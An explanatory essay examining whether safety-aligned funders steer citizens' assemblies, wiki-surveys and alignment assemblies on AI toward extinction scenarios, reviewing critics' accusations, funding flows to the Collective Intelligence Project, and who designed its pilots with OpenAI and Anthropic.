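# Do safety-aligned sponsors steer public engagement on AI toward extinction scenarios?

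## How can a sponsor shape what the public is asked about AI?

Public engagement on artificial intelligence means asking ordinary people what they want from the technology and passing their answers to those who build or regulate it. Governments fund some of this work, as do AI companies, charitable foundations and campaign groups. Some of these non-government sponsors list reducing catastrophic risk from AI among their aims. Such risks include mass death, a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, and an extinction scenario in which advanced AI kills everyone. Critics accuse these safety-aligned sponsors of using public engagement to put extinction ahead of present harms, the damage that AI systems already do through discrimination, surveillance, fraud, misinformation and lost work. The accusation concerns agenda control, the power to decide which questions, options and experts participants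 see.

### The forms of engagement

Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries are both mini-publics, groups of ordinary people chosen, usually by lot, to mirror a wider population. *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), collected close to 300 examples. In these processes, people meet for at least a full day, and often much longer, to agree on recommendations. According to an OECD overview, members hear from experts and interested parties, weigh the evidence with the help of facilitators, and write recommendations in their own words, and the public authority then replies to each one with reasons. The main difference between juries and assemblies is size. A jury generally has fewer than 50 members and an assembly at least 100, according to a rule of thumb from Go Vocal, a company that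 sells software for public participation.

An opinion poll requires much less effort from participants. A pollster asks a sample of the population fixed questions with fixed answers, and respondents choose whichever answer comes to mind. A deliberative poll combines polling with deliberation. Participants answer the same questions before and after a period of learning and discussion, so organisers can measure how far opinion moved.

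In a wiki-survey, participants vote on short statements online and can add their own for others to vote on. Polis, the best-known platform of this kind, looks for statements that win support from people who otherwise disagree. Organisers start the survey with seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on.

Alignment assemblies are mostly online processes that connect public input to decisions about AI. The name comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. It announced its first pilots, with OpenAI and Anthropic as partners, in *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*. Safety researchers use "alignment" for the technical problem of making an AI system pursue its designers' intended goals, but the project uses it more broadly to mean bringing technology into line with collective values. The name alone therefore does not show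 that an assembly is about catastrophe.

Campaigns differ from all of these because their organisers already have a conclusion and want the public to share it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it.

### Who the sponsors are

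Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. According to Campos and Schiff's history of funding for work on extreme AI risk, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a group of Oxford academics coined the term in 2011, and the movement later became a leading force in that funding. Many effective altruists hold some version of longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is among the most important moral tasks. For a longtermist, extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills most people, because it also prevents every later generation from existing. A small cut in its probability can therefore outweigh a large benefit today. But people can worry about AI and extinction without holding this view, since anyone who expects uncontrollable systems within a couple of decades has reason to fear for people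 already alive.

Three funders come up repeatedly in the debate. The largest is Coefficient Giving (2025), called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly directs the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who have given away more than $5 billion, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a report from Stanford University's centre on philanthropy. AI safety is one of more than a dozen causes it funds, alongside malaria, lead poisoning, housing and farm animals, but Campos and Schiff describe it as the main grantmaker on extreme AI risk, with $330 million in grants by 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives grants in rounds, on the recommendations of a changing panel, and most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It expected its 2026 rounds to distribute between $20 million and $40 million. The Future of Life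 Institute is funded by an endowment from the programmer Vitalik Buterin, and it makes grants and campaigns in its own name.

Safety-aligned sponsors differ in what they stand to gain. Philanthropies such as Coefficient Giving want progress on their chosen causes and sell nothing. AI laboratories that profess a safety mission, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, also sell AI products, and may want public input to guide their models, gain legitimacy or attract publicity. Advocacy groups want to change laws or company behaviour, and a finding that the public agrees with them helps them make their case. These interests can conflict. A group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI and a company that develops it may both talk about catastrophe while hoping the public will draw opposite conclusions.

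The categories overlap. The Future of Life Institute is both a funder and an advocate, and Tallinn sits on its board. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, a grant that some people in the movement still regard as a mistake because it may have sped up AI development. Holden Karnofsky built Open Philanthropy's AI programme. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei (Fortune, 2025).

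Critics often call this whole network "EA-linked", and some of those given the label reject it. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Future of Life Institute denies any affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism. It says that it takes no donations from AI companies, and that it also works on present-day problems such as addiction, psychological harm and job losses. When Open Philanthropy explained an earlier grant to the institute, it said it expected the institute's other donors to have largely similar values, and gave the effective altruism community as its example. Both statements can be true, because an organisation can take money from members of a movement without belonging to it. "EA-linked" may refer to a donor, a former job, a marriage or a shared belief, and these are very different grounds for suspicion.

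The division between "safety" people who care about extinction and "ethics" people who care about present harms is also oversimplified. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) treat the two camps as stereotypes and say the groups overlap, disagree internally and support many of the same policies. A sponsor's reputation is therefore a poor guide to what it presents to participants.

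### Where a sponsor can intervene

A foundation that pays for a jury of 40 people could ask them "What should be done about AI?" or "How should we prevent AI catastrophe?" By choosing the second wording, the foundation assumes that a catastrophe is possible, that people can prevent it and that preventing it is the jury's job. A juror who worries about software that rejects job applicants must first persuade the others that the subject is relevant, and one who finds catastrophe far-fetched has no way to answer. Whatever the jury recommends will concern catastrophe, and the foundation can then truthfully report that a representative group of citizens proposed action against it.

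The foundation had already chosen the topic. Another funder might have commissioned a jury on AI in policing or in schools. Sponsors can also let others help choose. The Collective Intelligence Project, for instance, invited readers to use Polis to suggest topics for its alignment assemblies.

Suppose the foundation also runs a wiki-survey to collect ideas from a larger group, and eight of its ten seed statements are about losing control of AI. Early participants vote on those statements, and later ones read them before writing their own, so the seeds suggest what kind of contribution belongs there. The jurors, meanwhile, watch a briefing film that could be accurate in every sentence yet spends twenty minutes on runaway AI and two on faulty welfare decisions. Three speakers on the expert panel might then have a lively argument about how to avert extinction, which would look like a balanced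 debate to the jurors even though nobody on the panel doubts that extinction is likely.

Moderation also gives a sponsor influence, because the moderators of a Polis conversation have to decide which participants' statements stay. If the official topic is catastrophe, they can remove a complaint about facial recognition as irrelevant, and a rule against off-topic statements will seem reasonable. The last opportunity is the final report, whose editors could open with a proposal that 22 jurors supported and leave one that 38 supported for an appendix.

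An organiser can make all of these choices in good faith. One who believes that extinction is the most urgent problem may regard this programme as fair, which is one reason to judge a process against standards written by someone other than the organiser, such as those in the OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* (2021).

| Point of intervention | Relevant OECD criteria |
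|---|---|
| Topic | The process has a suitable purpose, and it is clear how the recommendations will be used |
| Question | The wording is clear, unbiased and non-leading |
| Seed statements | No specific criterion; the design of online tools should be neutral and transparent |
| Briefing material | The information is neutral as a whole and covers diverse viewpoints; those who prepare it declare conflicts of interest |
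| Experts | Members hear a wide range of views and can request more information |
| Moderation | Facilitators are neutral on the issue; methods of counting votes are open to audit |
| Final report | Members have the final say over the wording of recommendations, and the report includes minority views |

The OECD also asks organisers to publish the source of their funding. Its criteria fit assemblies and juries best and offer much less guidance on wiki-surveys, where seed statements and moderation largely fill the role that briefings and experts have in a jury.

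Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call dependence on sponsors and organising committees the major weakness of citizens' assemblies. Sponsors and committees select the experts, set the priorities and control the pace of debate. Revel and Pénigaud write that assemblies "tend to inherit pre-framed questions", which they have so far struggled to redefine, and work on them much as one would solve a mathematical problem. Sociologists such as Pierre Bourdieu pointed out a similar weakness in polls decades ago. Pollsters decide which issues are worth a survey, and so help shape the opinion they claim to measure.

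Revel and Pénigaud have an alternative to promote, a type of AI software that would gather and summarise people's open-ended views without a committee in between. The software's designers would also have to make choices, and Revel and Pénigaud accept that every method of representing the will of a group depends on such choices. Their criticism of assemblies is still persuasive, but it applies to any sponsor, including a government ministry that wants support for its AI strategy. It shows that a safety-aligned sponsor could steer a process, but gives no reason to think that such sponsors do so more than others.

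### What an accusation of steering must establish

Steering here means using control of the agenda to move participants toward a conclusion or priority they would not have reached under a balanced design. To show that a safety-aligned sponsor has done this, a critic needs to establish that the sponsor paid for the engagement and controlled its design, that the content was slanted, and that the slant affected participants.

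Funding is the easiest form of influence to check, because many funders publish their grants. A critic has to show that the sponsor paid for the project, or at least for the organisation that ran it, though a general grant to an organisation is weaker evidence than a grant for a particular assembly. If the sponsor designed the project itself, its staff time can count in place of a grant.

Funding a project does not necessarily give a sponsor control over its questions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it generally does not track what recipients do after a grant, which would make it hard for the fund to edit those questions. The Future of Life Institute says its donors have no role in its decisions, apart from Tallinn as a board member. These are the organisations' own accounts, and a sponsor can also influence a project without giving instructions, because an applicant who hopes for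 a second grant may guess what the funder would like. Contracts, steering committee membership and the names on design documents are better evidence of control than a funder's assurances or a critic's suspicions.

To establish the third link, a critic must compare the question, seed statements, briefings and speakers presented to participants with a reasonable standard of balance. Mentioning extinction does not by itself make the material slanted. A sponsor with full control may still commission a fair process, particularly if it wants sceptical readers to believe the result.

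A sponsor's effect on participants is the hardest thing to prove. A lopsided briefing doesn't prove it, because jurors can ignore or resent the briefing. A change of opinion between the first day and the last doesn't prove steering either, because jurors are supposed to change their minds as they learn. A critic needs to compare the jurors with similar people who received balanced material, ideally in an experiment that randomly assigns people to balanced or lopsided material. Organisers of real assemblies seldom have a second assembly to compare.

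Only 7 per cent of the deliberative processes that the OECD studied for a 2020 report had an independent evaluation, while 67 per cent relied on members' own reports. Members know whether they felt free to speak, but most have never attended another assembly and may not notice that an expert or a whole topic is missing.

The importance of each of the four links depends on the form of engagement. The organisers of a campaign pay for it, control it and slant it openly, so the only link left to test is whether it changes minds. A jury or a wiki-survey is presented as showing what the public thinks, so a hidden slant would be a serious fault even if it changed few participants' minds. Suspicion of bias may do damage by itself. South Australia has not convened another citizens' jury since one on a nuclear waste facility that people perceived as biased, according to the Deliberative Democracy Digest's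 *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave*.

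## Who makes the accusation, and what exactly do they claim?

The critics who accuse safety-aligned sponsors of pushing extinction up the public agenda disagree about most other things. Researchers in AI ethics want stricter control of the AI industry, and many of them think talk of extinction helps companies avoid it. Allies of the industry want less regulation and see the same talk as a ploy to bring in more. Hype sceptics say a few rich donors manufactured the fear. Other critics work within existential-risk research, the study of threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They take such threats seriously but object to how their field treats dissent. Each accusation needs different evidence, and most concern the press, lobbying or research budgets and barely touch on public deliberation.

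### Competition for money and attention

The ethics researchers' complaint reached a wide audience in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in AI development. Many people who study the harm done by algorithms criticised the letter for dwelling on speculative risks and disregarding harms that AI companies were already causing. Bristow and colleagues, who collected the grievances of both sides, report that ethics researchers also say work on extinction risk takes money and expertise away from present harms. The researchers say that the safety side recruits better on university campuses and has got sympathisers into influential jobs, where they frame government policy around catastrophe. Some accuse it of trying to "hijack" the conversation among regulators, academics and funders.

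Some safety researchers deny that this imbalance exists. Others reply that if companies may soon build systems that nobody can control, working only on today's harms is futile. Much depends on whether money or attention given to one cause is taken from the other. A foundation with a fixed budget for AI has to choose between them. But a donor who pays for research on extinction might otherwise have bought malaria nets, in which case ethics researchers have lost nothing. Attention may be scarcer than money, but experiments are needed to tell whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

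A more hostile version of the complaint concerns ideology. Some ethics researchers use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace the fear of rogue AI to beliefs with roots in eugenics. Wallens (2026) also criticizes this ideology in *Red Lines*, arguing that technology industrialists' warnings of an AI apocalypse conceal reactionary aims. Wallens focuses on what executives and former employees tell the news media. Safety researchers object that the acronym lumps together separate ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

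The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) is closer to an accusation of agenda control. The Citizens, a British journalism and campaign group, investigated the members of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government body that the group said was driving the agenda of Britain's AI Safety Summit. It alleged conflicts of interest with large technology companies and said several members were adherents of effective altruism. Whoever sets a summit's agenda does decide what ministers discuss, but ministers and company executives are not a cross-section of the public, and the members' philosophy is weak evidence of what they put on the agenda.

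AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decisions, makes a more measured case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). It takes long-term risks seriously and accepts that future people matter. But it rejects a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, when existing systems already need governing.

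They object partly to the longtermist calculation in which even a small chance of extinction outweighs any harm confined to the present. Human rights carry too little weight in this calculation because nobody can put a comparable number on dignity. The probabilities are personal judgements that researchers collect by polling experts about something that has never happened. Loi and colleagues add that extinction looks like a neutral topic because everyone opposes it, but focusing on it draws attention away from arguments over who gains and who loses from AI. A citizens' jury on preventing extinction could seem uncontroversial for the same reason.

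The objection to the arithmetic applies only to longtermists, not to people who fear what AI could do to those already alive. Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists neglect dangers with long causal chains, such as human rights violations that erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against any threat. They admit that confirming this would require empirical research.

Their evidence of influence is grants and appointments. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and a fellowship programme through which it placed Max Katz with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the funder had access to a lawmaker's office, but not what Katz advised or whether Heinrich listened. AlgorithmWatch wants AI policy to be participatory,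 so it has good reason to care who designs citizens' assemblies, but its accusation here is about research funding and legislators.

### A manufactured concern

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, goes further than the ethics researchers. She argues that a small group of donors built the movement against AI extinction from the top down and made it look broad. She makes part of this argument in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, which relies heavily on old posts from effective altruists' own forums. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, said that effective altruism's other causes mattered only because they raised the movement's visibility and eventually drew people into "the actual plot". Two years later he wrote that extinction risk could not be the movement's public face. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supports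 work on AI risk, agreed that members should be fairly quiet about it in public.

Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement attracted donors and recruits with global poverty and then led them toward AI. The posts do show that prominent members thought strategically about what to tell outsiders. Some members disliked this. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, later wrote that the gap between the public material and the leaders' beliefs made him uneasy. A 2019 guide advised members to mention a wide range of causes so that newcomers would not feel misled.

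In the posts, however, the writers wanted to show the public malaria nets and keep extinction in the background, the reverse of what critics say sponsors do now. Weiss-Blatt's account of recent practice fits the accusation better. She says that AI safety organisations constantly study how messages about human extinction and a moratorium on AI affect people of different political parties, ages, education levels and occupations. The purpose of this survey research is persuasion, and she connects it to lobbying for strict licences, limits on open-source models and criminal liability for developers.

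Anyone who claims that poverty relief was a front also has to explain the size of the poverty budget. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and its main donors would give $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates work in global health. Spending on this scale cannot settle what the movement's founders intended in 2012, but it makes poverty relief hard to dismiss as mere recruitment.

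Weiss-Blatt is best known for her funding totals. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that by November 2025 she had traced more than $1 billion to a handful of donors. They included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a funding map totalling about $2.88 billion, of which about $2.03 billion, or 70 per cent, came from Coefficient Giving.

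The new total mixes past grants, transfers, recommendations and projected commitments. A past grant is money that a recipient has been promised or paid. A transfer moves money between organisations, so the same dollar can be counted twice if the recipient then grants it to someone else. A recommendation is advice to a donor, who may pay a different sum or nothing. A projected commitment is money that may arrive in future. The $2.88 billion is therefore a rough measure of the resources around the cause, not a record of spending to date, and the rise from $1 billion shouldn't be read as a year's growth.

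It is an even poorer measure of spending on public engagement. An earlier version of the map covered hundreds of entities, including university laboratories and blogs, and a grant for neural network research gives the funder no influence over a citizens' jury. The map is more useful as evidence that funding is concentrated, since one funder pays for a large part of this work, whatever the exact share.

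### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency when he turned Weiss-Blatt's research into a political accusation. In November 2025 he wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of billionaires from the effective altruism movement, had caused public distrust of AI. Roytburg reports that Sacks claimed "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. His accusation concerned public opinion and the media, and as evidence he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States.

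The poll cannot support that conclusion, because China and the United States also differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, any of which might explain the gap. Sacks would need to show that Americans who had encountered the funded messages became more hostile to AI than similar Americans who had not, and that they were worried about extinction. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson said that AI had enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supported nonpartisan work on both.

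Adelstein also objected to the focus on donors, arguing that some wealthy people's belief that AI could cause human extinction is no argument against the possibility. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the money as proof that the danger is imaginary, but a much weaker one to the ethics researchers, who could accept that extinction is possible and still object to a few donors deciding how often the public hears about it.

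The range of people who sign warnings about AI also counts against Sacks's picture of a single movement. A campaign by the Future of Life Institute won the support of Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser under President Obama. Other signatories included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their AI research. Few people would call Bannon or Beck effective altruists. The signatures show that people outside the movement share its worries, but the institute, a safety-aligned sponsor, organised the campaign and chose what to ask them to sign.

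Other accusers single out particular institutions. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* is about the Tarbell Center, which places journalism fellows at outlets such as Bloomberg, *Time* and the *Guardian* and gets a significant part of its money from Coefficient Giving. Another Dossier article, *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, alleges that effective altruists built a fake grassroots movement to win conservatives over to AI regulation. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks the outside experts who test AI models for dangerous abilities, and likens them to the researchers who advised social media companies on disinformation. Its concern is a proposal to place such evaluators inside AI companies by law.

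The charge about the media has some basis. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an eight-week fellowship that required online creators, some of them former climate activists, to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. That is an organised attempt to influence what people watch. But creators could meet the quota with videos about workplace automation, so the rule did not require them to cover any particular danger.

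### Dissent inside the field

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp work on existential risk, which makes it hard to attribute their criticism to a dislike of the subject. At the end of 2021 they published a paper arguing that the field lacked a rigorous and safe method, and they criticised the "techno-utopian approach", as they called it, which they considered dominant. Their complaint about dissent comes from the paper's review before publication. It had more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they had sought out as likely sceptics. Some reviewers engaged with the arguments and disagreed respectfully. Others, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared that the paper would offend important funders.

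Several of these scholars privately warned Cremer and Kemp that anyone who criticised central figures in effective altruism might be unable to get funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether this fear was justified. It could do harm even if it was not, because researchers who expect punishment will censor themselves. Their impression was also that a reviewer's identification with effective altruism was the best predictor of a hostile reaction, but the group was small and nobody else can check this without the reviews.

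Cremer called for the movement to break up its large funding bodies, protect whistle-blowers, pay for critical work and make its funding decisions transparent. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied that the episode pained him and offered to find money for critics of its ideas. The offer is evidence that the movement was not uniformly hostile to dissent, but a critic who accepted it would still depend on the people they were criticising. An organiser of citizens' juries who relied on the same few donors might feel a similar pressure. However, Cremer and Kemp's evidence comes from academic research, and they criticise how the field governs itself.

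### Who pays for the attacks

Safety advocates have in turn questioned who funds their accusers. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts that drew 173 million views, and a wave of attacks on AI safety groups followed. Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from X for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an analysis for the website Model Republic, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belongs to the "woke left". All nine became much more frequent immediately after Coxon's resignation.

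Johnston traced much of this activity to accounts tied to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups that the AI industry supports. These included the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. But Johnston concedes that some of the most vocal critics have no known ties to the industry, and that a few on the left dismiss safety fears as industry hype. He also accepts that many safety groups are well funded and work hard to get their message to the public, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

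Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for stricter scrutiny of AI companies, so he has a side in this dispute. He used keywords to find accounts making the attacks, but this method can't show whether a sudden surge came from coordination or from accounts reacting to the same sensational news. The evidence that particular accounts have ties to the industry is stronger than the evidence that they acted on a joint plan.

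A later investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, identified more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". It inferred most of the payments from patterns in the posts, most of which gave no sign of sponsorship. One post, which the influencer labelled as an advertisement, mentioned Build American AI, a group with connections to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

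Election spending is easier to trace. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and the investor Ron Conway. By October 2026 the committee had reported a quarter without new donations, and committees that favour AI safety had also become a major source of campaign money. Hashim and Irwin write for *Transformer*, which the Tarbell Center published at the time, so they too belong to the network that The Dossier attacks.

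The two sides are also partly linked financially. The technology news site TNW points out that money for AI safety originates in the same handful of companies, whether it comes from founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate budgets. That fits poorly with Sacks's account of a network hostile to the industry, and gives the ethics researchers another reason for suspicion. None of this would excuse a safety-aligned foundation that misled a jury with a slanted briefing, and the industry's payments to influencers would not make the jury's verdict more reliable.

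### The missing critic of an assembly

No known critic names a particular citizens' assembly and uses its question, briefing material or list of speakers to show a slant toward extinction scenarios. Such a critic may exist, but the prominent accusers rely on other kinds of evidence.

| Accuser | Main target | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics researchers | Research funding, regulators and media attention | The 2023 pause letter, campus recruitment, influential appointments |
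| AlgorithmWatch | Research funding and lawmakers | Grant totals, a fellow placed with a senator |
| The Citizens | The agenda of a government summit | Affiliations of taskforce members |
| Nirit Weiss-Blatt | Recruitment, message testing, media and lobbying | Forum posts, funding totals |
| David Sacks | Media and public opinion | Weiss-Blatt's research, a poll in two countries |
| The Dossier | Journalism, and lobbying of conservatives | Funding of the Tarbell Center and of advocacy groups |
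| Foundation for Freedom Online | Safety evaluators and regulation | Careers and partnerships of the evaluators |
| Cremer and Kemp | Debate within existential-risk research | Reviewers' reactions and private warnings |

Surveys have attracted somewhat more specific criticism. For example, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints of bias in a poll by AI Impacts, which has some Open Philanthropy funding. However, that poll questioned AI researchers, not the public.

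Writers who examine public participation in AI tend to have other worries. *Going public* (2023), which draws on interviews with staff at commercial AI laboratories about their use of public participation, records a fear of "participation washing", in which a company consults people so that it can call a decision fair. In *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens’ assemblies can help*, Stilgoe discusses a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for an AI model. He quotes two statements from it, that the AI should not be toxic and that it should be interesting. Neither concerns extinction, though two examples cannot represent the whole list.

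The nearest thing to the missing critic is Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to guide its models. Moats and Ganguly read the company's call for proposals and the teams' reports, questioned representatives of about half the teams, and looked for assumptions that almost everyone had taken for granted. They identified six:

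- participation must work at a large scale;
- it should concern a single model;
- one form of participation will suit everyone;
- its goal is to extract abstract principles;
- participants should reach consensus on those principles;
- the participants should be representative of the public.

None of these objections is about extinction, but the study gives evidence that a sponsor shaped public engagement. OpenAI's call required experiments with at least 500 participants and described a hypothetical system based on Polis. Almost all the teams then produced variations on Polis. Applicants could see from the call what OpenAI had in mind, so it did not need to dictate their designs.

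The format also limited what participants could usefully say. An artist who objects to a company training on her pictures has little to contribute to an exercise about how a finished chatbot should answer questions. Moats and Ganguly compare this with public hearings on nuclear power in Britain in the 1970s, where the rules on evidence sidelined activists who wanted to argue about cost instead of safety.

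## Which deliberations did safety-aligned money pay for, and who designed them?

OpenAI published its call for proposals, so anyone can compare it with the designs that the ten teams produced. Charitable funders usually publish only a recipient, a sum and a line about the purpose. To find out who chose a question, a reader has to compare that line with the recipient's own account of its work. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) is the best organisation to check this way, because it gave alignment assemblies their name and has received money from both Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute.

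### Who pays for CIP

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists three recommended grants from Tallinn to CIP, totaling $1.3 million. The 2023 grant was $300,000 for general support. The two 2024 grants were $500,000 for general support and $500,000 for CIP's "Global Representation/Constitutions Project". The Future of Life Institute's *Collective Intelligence Project* (2023), a short public notice, lists a fourth grant of $150,000 for "Alignment Assemblies for Legitimate AI Governance".

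Anyone who searched only for payments made directly to CIP would miss $600,000 of its income. Until CIP became a tax-exempt non-profit in its own right in 2024, the RadicalxChange Foundation was its fiscal sponsor, meaning it accepted donations on CIP's behalf. Tallinn's grant for the constitutions project went through RadicalxChange, as did $100,000 of core support for CIP from the Ford Foundation, listed in its June 2023 grant record, *RadicalXChange Foundation LTD*.

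The Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report* lists seven funders: Omidyar, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, Google (through its charitable arm and its Jigsaw unit), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute, the Ford Foundation and One Project. Two of the seven are safety-aligned, but those two account for $1.45 million of the $1.55 million in grants described above. Neither figure is a good measure of how much CIP depends on safety-aligned money, because the annual report gives no amounts, and Omidyar or Google could have given more than Tallinn.

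Sums of this size can pay for a lot of online deliberation. CIP estimates that an in-person deliberative poll costs $1 million to $2 million and a global assembly more than $10 million. It says the first pilot of its Global Dialogues, which questioned 1,200 people in 68 countries, was 10 to 100 times cheaper. At these prices, whether a whole programme goes ahead could plausibly depend on a single donor's grant.

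### General support and tied grants

CIP can spend general support on anything within its mission, including salaries, rent and software, but it has to spend a tied grant on a named project. Of the $1.45 million from Tallinn and the institute, $800,000 was general support and $650,000 was tied. The fund describes the constitutions grant as "general support of" that project, which blurs the distinction a little. CIP apparently had to spend the money on the project but could decide how.

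A tied grant is better evidence of control than an untied one. The funder has normally read a proposal and chosen that project over others, and can ask afterwards whether it took place. The Future of Life Institute exercised a mild form of agenda control when it chose to pay for alignment assemblies. But "legitimate AI governance" could cover almost any question about AI, from copyright to machine takeover. A grant for "assemblies on preventing AI takeover" would have restricted the agenda much more.

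General support gives a donor no direct say over a particular question, but it can make an organization depend on that donor more broadly. CIP loses one project if a tied grant ends, but it may lose the people who run all of its projects if it loses a general grant that covers several salaries. No known critic has pointed to evidence that this dependence affected CIP's work, such as a subject it dropped or a finding it softened.

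The institute's notice and the entries on the fund's list contain no conditions on questions, briefing materials or experts, and no mention of a steering-group seat or right of approval. Funders rarely publish full grant agreements, so a condition could still exist, but there is no public evidence of one.

The dates also make it less likely that the institute influenced the earliest assemblies. CIP ran its survey with OpenAI in June 2023 and had results from its work with Anthropic by October, the month the institute published its notice, though the institute may have agreed to the grant earlier. Tallinn's first grant dates from the first half of 2023, so it could have paid staff who worked on both projects.

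The fund's changing panel of assessors may depart from the donors' priorities, which would make any influence Tallinn has on CIP less direct. However, the fund lists both 2024 grants under an Initiative Committee, separately from its regular rounds, so the panel may have assessed only the first $300,000.

In the same year the committee recommended $75,000 from Tallinn for FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Researchers present much of the work on current harms there, and CIP presented its project with Anthropic there. A grant from a donor who fears extinction is therefore not necessarily meant to spread that fear.

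### Who wrote the designs

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) did most of the design work for its survey of 1,000 Americans about AI risks. CIP wrote the question and 92 seed statements, set the moderation rules in advance and picked the six participants who met OpenAI. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) calls OpenAI a "committed audience", meaning the company agreed to attend a roundtable and to consider and respond to the findings. OpenAI also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. CIP thanks One Project for supporting "this project", without stating an amount, and academic groups including GovLab and GETTING-Plurality. The acknowledgements mention neither Tallinn nor the Future of Life Institute.

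OpenAI could influence the survey's subject without writing any of the statements. A key principle of CIP's alignment assemblies is that a process should aim at a concrete decision, which protects participants from being consulted and then ignored. But the subject then has to be something the partner can decide. CIP built this survey around evaluations, the tests that reveal how a model behaves and what risks it poses. Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at OpenAI, described evaluations as "actionable and important for AI companies", according to *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023), an article on OpenAI's own forum. A survey meant to inform a legislature might have started from a different decision and so asked a different question.

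Anthropic had a larger part in the other well-known pilot, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for an AI model. TIME's *Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth* reports that Huang and Siddarth, who founded the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), convinced the company to help them run it. CIP's *Alignment Assemblies* says CIP and Anthropic led the project together. Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley* reports that the two organisations selected the sample with a market research firm, CIP moderated the statements, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on 75 principles drawn from them.

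Anthropic's technology also determined the form of the answers. The company already had a method for steering a model through written principles, which made it a promising starting point, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants wrote principles because that was what the method could use. Anthropic also contributed staff time. Among the alignment assemblies, this is the clearest example of a safety-aligned sponsor sharing control of the design, regardless of the content.

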